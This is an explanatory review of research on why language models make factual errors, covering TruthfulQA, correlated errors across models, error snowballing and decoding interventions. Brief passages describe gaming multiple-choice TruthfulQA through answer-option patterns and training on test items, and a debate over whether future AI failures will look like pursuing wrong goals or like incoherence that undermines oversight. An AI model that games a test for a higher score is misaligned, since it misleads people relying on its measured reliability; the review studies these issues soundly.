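Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in the text the model learned from. They contrast these with errors that come from learning too little, such as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A model that learned more from its text should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it would be better at reproducing what people write.

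The 2021 results fitted this prediction. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that it will shatter into a million pieces, while the 175-billion-parameter model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. This pattern, in which larger models do worse, is called inverse scaling. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

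The scoring rule somewhat favoured small models. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statement, so "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both passed. Larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to make errors. But larger models also did worse on a test that compared the probabilities models assigned to ready-made true and false answers, where vagueness can't help.

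The selection of questions could also have produced the trend. Lin and colleagues tested their first batch on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. Choosing questions that the largest model fails makes it look worse than the smaller GPT-3 models. However, the GPT-Neo/J models weren't used to select questions, and they showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This makes it unlikely that the form of the questions caused the trend, though Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler weaknesses unrelated to imitation.

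### Why later models do better

Inverse scaling on TruthfulQA didn't last. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported in an update, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Scores also seemed to rise with size among base models, although Evans and colleagues weren't sure whether this held when the models wrote their own answers. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training made a large difference.

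A myth in the training text therefore doesn't permanently limit how far the error rate can fall. A large model's training text usually includes the correction as well as the myth, and post-training can teach the model to favor the correction. The reversal also shows the risk of extrapolating from the models available in 2021, when the trend across sizes suggested that larger models would be less and less truthful. However, some of the later improvement may be specific to the test, since developers may have trained their models on TruthfulQA or questions inspired by it.

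Another problem with the multiple-choice version is that many of its wrong options paraphrase each other. Since only one option is right, a model can often eliminate those that mean the same thing without knowing anything about the subject. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. Style can also help a model guess. According to *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

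Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar length and format. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, which the team took as evidence that the models hadn't been exploiting the extra options. This evidence is weak, because a blind guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with the original five or six. High scores on the old multiple-choice test may therefore overstate how well a model avoids misconceptions. The written-answer version avoids these shortcuts, but its answer key isn't perfect. An outside checker disagreed with the key on 7 of 100 questions, though Lin and colleagues suspect that the checker was wrong on some of them.

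### Training on consistent and inconsistent errors

TruthfulQA can't show how a myth's frequency in the training text affects a model, because nobody controlled that text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. In one condition, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, like a misconception that everyone shares. In others, they followed up to ten different false rules, so they disagreed with one another.

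Krestnikov first measured pair accuracy, which is how often a model finds the right solution more probable than one particular wrong solution. The aggregate share instead compares the probability of the right solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that the false rules could produce. These are the results for models with 3.5 million parameters, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions:

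| Competing false rules | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share of the right solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 38.7% |

A model can score high pair accuracy without preferring the truth if the falsehoods in its training text are inconsistent. Suppose a model simply copies the frequencies in that text and gives the right solution a probability of 50%. With one false rule, the wrong solution also gets 50%, and the comparison is a tie. With ten false rules that all give different answers, each wrong solution gets only 5%, so the right one wins every comparison, although the wrong solutions still total 50%. Krestnikov originally argued from pair accuracy that models reject inconsistent falsehoods, but withdrew the argument after calculating the aggregate share.

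The copying model is wrong on half its tries whether there is one false rule or ten, so its total Brier error is 1 in both cases. With one false rule, bias² and variance are both 0.5, and a vote over many tries is a coin toss. With ten, bias² falls to 0.275 and variance rises to 0.725, and the vote gives the right answer. Disagreement among false sources therefore turns some of the bias into variance. This makes the error easier to remove by voting, but a single answer is no more reliable.

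A larger model, with 86 million parameters, did show a modest preference for the right solution when each wrong solution contained an error picked at random. The right solution's aggregate share was 59.0%, against the 50% expected from copying. When the errors followed one rule, the share was 48.8%. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, with 54% to 57% for random errors and 49% to 51% for a single rule, so greater size didn't help them reject the consistent falsehood.

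A model can still favor the right answer when the false one is consistent. In another experiment, a single rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and the 86-million-parameter model gave the right solution a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov doesn't know what made this rule different.

Mathematics is also unusual because a model can learn a general method for finding the right answer. Krestnikov therefore ran a version with Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently in the false half, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models predicted the true version better in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The models were far smaller than commercial ones and had no post-training, but the experiment supports the idea that predicting text doesn't by itself favour a true account over an equally common and consistent false one.

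### Why more of the same text doesn't help

Suppose that 60% of the passages answering a question give a myth and 40% give the truth. If a model assigns the myth a probability of p, its average loss in pretraining is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.6. Ten times as much text with the same mixture doesn't move this minimum.

More training text can make the error more consistent. If a model trains on 11 passages drawn at random from a mixture that is 60% false, most of them will be true about 25% of the time. With 101 passages, this happens only about 2% of the time. In Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%.

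A model that has learned a falsehood from its training text may still give the true answer some of the time, so variation between its answers doesn't prove that the text was sound. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example gives the true answer on 40% of tries. At a temperature of 0, it always gives the myth, as does a majority vote over many samples.

To remedy this, a developer can add reliable sources to the training data, give them more weight, or use post-training to make the model answer as those sources do. The model's output also depends on context, because a sentence in a medical textbook continues differently from one in a collection of folk remedies. The relevant mixture of answers is therefore the one in text that resembles the prompt. This may partly explain why base models improved on TruthfulQA as they grew, since a larger model may be better at recognizing which kind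 of text it is continuing.

### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Separately trained models should learn the same falsehood if it is common in the text they share, but random guesses should rarely coincide. If a question has 100 plausible answers and only one is right, two models that guess evenly among the wrong answers agree with a probability of 1/99, or about 1%. For k answers, the probability is 1/(k − 1), the baseline that Bradley (2024) used to compare models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*. Over 100 such questions that both models get wrong, we would expect about one match by chance. Five or more matches would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such comparisons.

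Li applied this idea to the fifth and sixth tiers of the test of obscure facts described in the previous section. "Hallucination similarity" is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both answer wrongly. It excludes questions that either model declined to answer.

| Models compared | Hallucination similarity | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 0.56 | Same underlying model |
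| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 0.89 (9 questions) | Further training of the same model |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 0.23 | Further training of the same model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 0.02 (48 questions) | Retrained |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.09 (33 questions) | Retrained |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0.00 (15 questions) | Retrained |
| Models from different developers | Median 0.00, mean 0.02 | Mostly independent |

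Similarity was also below 0.10 between GPT-5 and 5.1, between 5.1 and 5.2, and between 5.3 and 5.4. On questions this obscure, a new version usually doesn't repeat its predecessor's wrong answer. It may answer correctly or decline, and if it is wrong again, it usually gives a different wrong answer. An error that one model repeats every time can therefore be an accident of that model's training. As the second section uses the terms, such an error is bias in the finished model but variance across training runs.

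The individual comparisons are uncertain because few questions qualify. If two models shared 18% of their wrong answers, they would have about a 5% chance of sharing none out of 15. Li's interpretations of closed models also rest largely on the similarity scores. One of the few outside checks is Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.1 as a post-training update, which agrees with Li's result.

Invented references also tend to differ between models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for scholarly references in four fields and looked them up in three databases. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the references appeared to be invented. But when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for references that one model gave at least twice for the same prompt. Some inventions evidently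 recur within one model without appearing in others.

Models share some of the names they invent in computer code. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied non-existent components that models used in programs written in Rust. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other invented names. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead models to the same confusions. Programmers also name modules by convention, so two models making sensible guesses are more likely to agree on a module name than on a birthday.

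### Agreement on multiple-choice tests

Models give the same wrong answer far more often when they choose from a list. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

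In the Hugging Face data, models from the same developer agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and models that also shared a base architecture agreed another 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. On HELM, agreement was typically about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher.

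Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer, given their accuracies, if they were right or wrong independently of each other and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or 64.4%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is 0.30. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used.

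This measure also counts agreement on right answers, so it can rise even when the models share no false answers. Suppose both models always answer the easier half of the questions correctly and are right on 60% of the harder half, with independent errors. Their accuracy is again 80%, and their similarity is 0.125 just because the same questions are easy for both. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty didn't explain the trend. The rate of agreement when both models are wrong, which Kim, Garg and colleagues used, is closer to a test for shared false answers.

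Asking several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

The gap between Li's 2% and the figures of 42% to 87% is partly due to the number of possible answers, but even ten-option questions produced more than three times the agreement expected by chance. The subject matter also differs: Li asked about facts that few texts mention, whereas exam questions cover well-documented subjects and include wrong options meant to tempt people. Models are more likely to share a misconception when there is enough text for them to learn it from.

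### Other reasons for agreement

The simplest alternative explanation for two models giving the same false answer is shared ancestry. On HELM, two Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, probably because one was built from the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87%, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. Such pairs can't count as two independent pieces of evidence that a falsehood is in the web's text.

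Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, can pass errors from one company's models to another's. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 had a hallucination similarity of 0.36 to 0.50 with models from four other developers, which Li attributes to training on a mixture of their outputs. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer on 8 of 21 questions. That is far more than the 2% average would predict, but Li doesn't treat it as proof of copying, because 21 questions are too few to rule out an innocent explanation. For example, both models may have made the same obvious guess.

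Obvious guesses can greatly raise the rate at which models agree by chance. Suppose half of all wrong guesses on the 100-answer question fall on one default, such as a round year, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 98 wrong answers. Two independent models that both guess wrong then agree about 25% of the time instead of 1%, although neither has learned a falsehood about the subject.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, showed how strong such defaults can be. They had models make up a concept in a field such as physics, write a four-option question about it and mark one option as correct. Other models then answered without seeing any explanation of the concept. They picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and 86% of the time when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the concept. Because the concepts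 were made up, no training text could have contained the answers. A tendency to pick the longest option or the one with the most predictable wording explained only part of the agreement.

Bradley had GPT-4o choose from three possible answers, listed in random order, without the question. It still strongly preferred particular answers, sometimes the same wrong ones it chose when given the question. A wrong answer that stays popular without the question probably reflects a default guess. Preferences for particular options can also make some wrong answers popular, so *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and Claude models with a baseline that kept each model's pattern of wrong choices. One of its comparisons had only 12 shared wrong answers, and the excess over this baseline wasn't statistically significant.

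Ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys can make models look wrong together when they are right. If two scientists have the same name, as in some of the questions that Li removed, several models may describe the better-known one. Bradley examined the seven questions on the MMLU-Pro test for which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and it was marked wrong. For six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer marked wrong for 6 of 198 science problems. Two of these answers matched the key but were in a different format, and a third gave the correct energy per mole where the key gave it per gram.

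Faulty answer keys account for a larger share of a better model's measured errors, as the third section explained, so they can also make better models appear to share more errors. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and that two models make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model knows the true answer to 50% of the questions, they will give the same answer to about 34% of the questions that the key marks wrong for both. If each knows 90%, they will give the same answer to about 73%. Bradley found that most keys were sound, so faulty keys can't explain the high agreement among weaker models, but they could account for part of the increase in agreement as accuracy rises.

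## How the mix of errors changes with model size and answer length

Better models agree with one another more often when they are wrong, but that doesn't show whether each model has become more consistent with itself. Hägele and colleagues measured this by asking each model the same questions at least 30 times and splitting its error into bias and variance. They mainly report error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance.

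Two of the tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), are relevant to factual errors. Both are multiple choice, and many of their questions require reasoning as well as knowledge, so the results may not carry over to recalling a fact such as a stranger's birthday.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, the team used the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on. They sorted 5,700 MMLU questions into equal groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, so they used reasoning length as a measure of difficulty.

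Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate at all difficulty levels, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. As models grew, error-incoherence therefore declined on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Results were similar on GPQA and for the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, except that error-incoherence didn't rise for Llama 3 on the hardest MMLU questions.

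Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise while variance falls if bias falls faster. Suppose a small model's error on hard questions is half bias and half variance, and a model ten times larger has 50% less bias and 30% less variance. The larger model's total error is 40% lower, but variance makes up 58% of it.

On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more likely to be the same each time. Tan and colleagues found a similar shift towards self-consistent errors. But faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern (see the third section).

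Error-incoherence is also the largest share of the error that averaging could remove. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E, as the second section described, and the team confirmed this on GPQA with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. If variance makes up 58% of the error, averaging ten answers removes 52% of the total.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

In a February 2026 blog post, Hägele and colleagues asked whether future AI systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by being "a hot mess". They took their results as evidence that failures will look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

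*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a response on the forum LessWrong, calls the technical definition of incoherence uninteresting and argues that the researchers confused it with the word's ordinary meaning. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent despite being nearly always right, and a broken program that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. The response also objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes cases where larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew.

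Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. In two of three settings, more intelligent systems had clearly higher error-incoherence, and in the third the results were mixed. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it to clarify that error-incoherence measures the share of error due to variance, not total error.

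For factual errors, the objection to the definition matters little, because the share of error that comes from variance is useful to someone deciding whether to ask a question again, as long as they also look at the total error. The objection about emphasis matters more, because neither of the two settings with a clear trend involved factual questions. One was a survey in which people ranked AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence and coherence. In the other, very small networks learned to imitate an optimization program. Results were mixed on MMLU, where the direction of the trend depended on question difficulty.

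### Longer reasoning and more varied answers

Error-incoherence depended more on how long a model reasoned than on the model's size. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini all had higher error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for longer. On GPQA, the relationship between reasoning length and error-incoherence was almost identical for Qwen3 models of every size.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning had similar accuracy to the rest but substantially higher error-incoherence.

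Another critic suggested that the questions themselves could still cause this. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers, whichever model produced them.

Length could also result from uncertainty. If a model gives two options similar probabilities, it may reason for longer and then settle on either one. The team's test of reasoning budgets, the settings that let a model think for longer, fits this explanation. If length itself made answers erratic, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence, but it slightly reduced it for every model except Sonnet 4. Althoubi likewise found that turning reasoning on made a model's wrong answers more alike.

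Whatever causes the correlation, a user can treat unusually long reasoning about a factual question as a sign that a second try is more likely to give a different answer. But making the model reason less wouldn't necessarily make its answers more consistent.

### How an early slip becomes a fixed premise

These tests compare final answers with each other, but chatbots often write several paragraphs in which later sentences depend on earlier ones. If sampling happens to produce a wrong year, the model generates the rest of its answer from text that includes that year.

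Suppose a chemist was born in 1950 and won a prize in 1990. A model writing the chemist's biography gives the correct birth year 70% of the time and 1960 the other 30%. Later in the biography, it calculates the chemist's age at the time of the prize from the birth year it wrote, so it gives 40 if it wrote 1950 and 30 if it wrote 1960. Over many new biographies, the error in the age has a bias² of 0.18 and a variance of 0.42, and a majority vote would give the correct age, 40. But if a biography already contains 1960, the model gives 30 every time it continues from there, so the bias² is 2 and the variance is 0.

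The wrong year came from variance between answers, but it now acts as a bias within this one. Regenerating only the sentence about the prize won't help, because the wrong year is still there. Starting a new conversation gives the model another chance to get the year right.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied such chains of errors in ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked about the false justifications separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

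The wrong answers that started these chains were mostly due to bias rather than chance, since GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly and both models did about as badly at higher temperatures. Those answers then led the models to make further false claims that they could otherwise recognize as wrong. Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced the errors and eliminated them on the senator questions.

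### Planting errors in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the effect of earlier errors by inserting them deliberately. Models kept a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt, and the researchers replaced some of the model's previous totals with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less often the model added correctly on the hundredth turn, even though the scoring gave credit for adding correctly to a wrong total.

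Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the same effect, so size didn't eliminate it. But Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected even when all the previous totals were wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those totals.

Reasoning doesn't always protect a model, however. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of 13 competition problems, it fell from 52% to 19% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 88% to 82% for GPT-5 and from 94% to 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most tasks. The exception was MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, so wrong facts may be easier for models to discard than wrong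 reasoning.

In the same study, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own solution, while a majority vote over independent solutions steadily improved accuracy. One mistake can influence every later revision, so variance that voting could have removed becomes bias.

A model that usually solves a problem may still fail when the conversation contains earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt spatial puzzles 50 times each, with and without such answers. GPT-4.1's success on a puzzle without wrong answers barely predicted its success after two of them (rank correlation 0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correlation was 0.52, so it was more likely to still solve the puzzles it could reliably solve without them.

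### False claims in ordinary prose

None of these experiments tested free recall of facts, and the best evidence on biographies is less worrying. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at different lengths. The share of true claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words.

Earlier errors explained little of this decline. A claim was slightly more likely to be false if the previous one was, but the correlation was only about 0.1 and disappeared for claims further apart. The researchers also planted errors in the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birthday from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. After a planted error, 91.2% of claims in the rest of the biography were true, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.

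The planted errors were a mild test, because few facts about an actor's career depend on their exact birthday. The result shows that a false statement doesn't generally make the rest of a biography less accurate. A false statement could still cause errors in claims that follow from it, such as the chemist's age.

Zhao and colleagues found better support for another explanation, that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words about either a person's early life or their career, 86.0% of the claims were true. When it split 400 words between the two topics, 88.3% were true. With only 200 words for each topic, the model could leave out more of the details it recalled less reliably. The accuracy of a fixed-length section barely changed when the text before it was longer.

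If this explanation is right, long answers contain more errors mainly because they include more obscure facts, which the model often has to guess. Those errors should vary from one answer to the next, as wrong birthdays do, but the researchers didn't compare repeated biographies of the same person to check.

### Do larger models become less reliable?

Chakrabarti (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that larger models know more but deteriorate faster over the course of an answer. He tested 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, all without reasoning. In most of the tests, a Claude model with web search split the answers into single claims and checked them. Chakrabarti then estimated each model's rate of false claims at the start and end of an answer, and called the relative rise "degradation".

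The table gives the results for Qwen3 on biographies and on LongFact++, a set of questions on many subjects. The rates at the end are calculated from the starting rate and the degradation.

| Model size | False claims in biographies, start → end | Degradation | False claims on LongFact++, start → end | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97% → 99% | 2% | 63% → 72% | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 90% → 95% | 6% | 38% → 57% | 49% |
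| 4 billion | 67% → 92% | 39% | 27% → 49% | 87% |
| 8 billion | 42% → 69% | 63% | 21% → 42% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 16% → 36% | 127% | 19% → 34% | 82% |
| 32 billion | 14% → 45% | 230% | 11% → 28% | 153% |

The 32-billion-parameter model has the highest degradation largely because it starts with so few false claims. The smallest model cannot degrade as much on biographies, because its rate of 97% can rise by only about 3% before reaching 100%. The larger model is still far more reliable in absolute terms. Even at the end of a biography, its rate of false claims is less than half the smallest model's.

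The ranking also depends on counting false claims rather than true ones. In the biographies, the share of claims that were true fell from 86% to 55% for the largest model and from 3.0% to 1.4% for the smallest. In relative terms, the largest model lost 37% and the smallest about half, so the smallest deteriorates faster by this measure.

It is fairer to compare the odds that a claim is false, which don't favour either way of counting. Over a LongFact++ answer, these odds grew 1.5-fold for the smallest model, 2.7-fold for the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.2-fold for the 14-billion-parameter model and 3.1-fold for the largest. In the biographies, they grew most for the 4-billion-parameter model. The smallest models seem to deteriorate less, perhaps because they have few well-known facts to run out of, but from 4 billion parameters upwards the deterioration doesn't increase steadily with size.

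The larger models' advantage was smallest on a third set of prompts, about subjects from real conversations with chatbots. The share of false claims rose from 45% to 85% for the largest Qwen3 model and from 89% to 92% for the smallest. The checker used only ten web pages per subject and counted a claim as false if those pages didn't mention it, so it may have counted some true but minor details near the end of an answer as errors.

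### One false claim after another

Chakrabarti also measured how often one false claim follows another. In answers containing both true and false claims, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made a false claim 74% of the time after a true one and 80% after a false one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29% and 50%. The paper bases its statement that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster" on the ratio of these rates, which rose from 1.08 to 1.71. But the larger model was less likely to make a false claim in either case. The difference between the rates was 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 points for the other three, so it hardly changed above 1.7 billion parameters.

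False claims also clustered at temperature zero, so the clustering doesn't depend on random sampling. But the clustering doesn't prove that one false claim causes the next, because neighbouring sentences often cover the same obscure part of someone's life, and the model may have learned little about any of it.

### A different meaning of bias

Chakrabarti traces the problem to what the paper calls "risk", using a decomposition that resembles the one in the second section but measures something else. It compares a model with a larger one, the "oracle", on each possible next token:

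δ = log(model's probability) − log(oracle's probability)

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The averages give more weight to tokens to which the smaller model assigns higher probability. Chakrabarti calls the first term on the right-hand side bias² and the second term risk.

Here "bias" means distance from another model, which can itself be wrong. Qwen3-32B, the oracle for the main comparison, got only 65% of its own biography claims right. Risk also doesn't measure the variance between repeated answers. If both models guess a birthday evenly among 365 dates, δ is zero for every date, so bias² and risk are both zero even though the model's answers vary from try to try and are nearly always wrong.

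Risk's share of the total rose from 31% in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 49% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Both terms shrank, but bias² shrank faster. We would expect this whenever a model comes closer to its oracle. Suppose a model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%. Risk makes up 67% of the total if the oracle gives them 99% and 1%, 91% if it gives them 80% and 20%, and 99% if it gives them 60% and 40%. When two models nearly agree, the average of δ is about half its variance, and both are small, so the square of the average is much smaller than the variance. The rising share is therefore weak evidence that larger models fail in a new way.

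The paper's more informative measurements are from around the start of a false claim. The model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply there, then fell halfway back to normal within a single token. Its disagreement with the oracle took about three to five tokens to fall halfway back. This fits the idea that a slip becomes a premise for what follows, since the model quickly becomes confident again. But a few tokens are only a short phrase, so the result doesn't show that the effect lasts for a whole answer.

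Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, was about 30% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that such detectors miss errors that result from earlier ones. The scoring method may partly explain the difference. It sorted 25 sampled answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. An invented detail that no other answer mentioned would therefore score zero, the same as a claim that all of them supported.

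### Steering a model away from false claims

To test whether risk causes false claims, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside the smaller model. When the oracle strongly favoured a token that the smaller model underrated, a program adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for the next two tokens. The program made tokens with a δ far from the average less likely, which reduced the variance of δ without changing its average.

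With the best settings, false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models. The rate fell from 22% to 9% for Qwen3-14B and from 46% to 12% for Llama 3.2 3B. When the program was set to increase the variance instead, the Qwen and OLMo models didn't improve, so disturbing the text alone didn't produce the benefit.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The Qwen and OLMo models had only about 20 test answers each, and Chakrabarti chose the best settings for each model after seeing the results. The program also used the oracle's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's better knowledge, even with the average of δ held constant. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit for methods of this kind, because a practical method wouldn't have the oracle.

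Another experiment adjusted only the words between two consecutive false claims. The second claim then came out true in 21% to 60% of cases. But Chakrabarti had selected places where this claim was originally false, so regenerating the text would sometimes have produced a true one anyway. In Qwen3-8B's ordinary text, the claim after a false one was true 35% of the time across all answers and 50% of the time in mixed answers. The intervention did no better, at 33% to 39%. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 50% to 52% with the intervention and 25% to 40% in ordinary text, so the intervention may have prevented some of that model's false claims.
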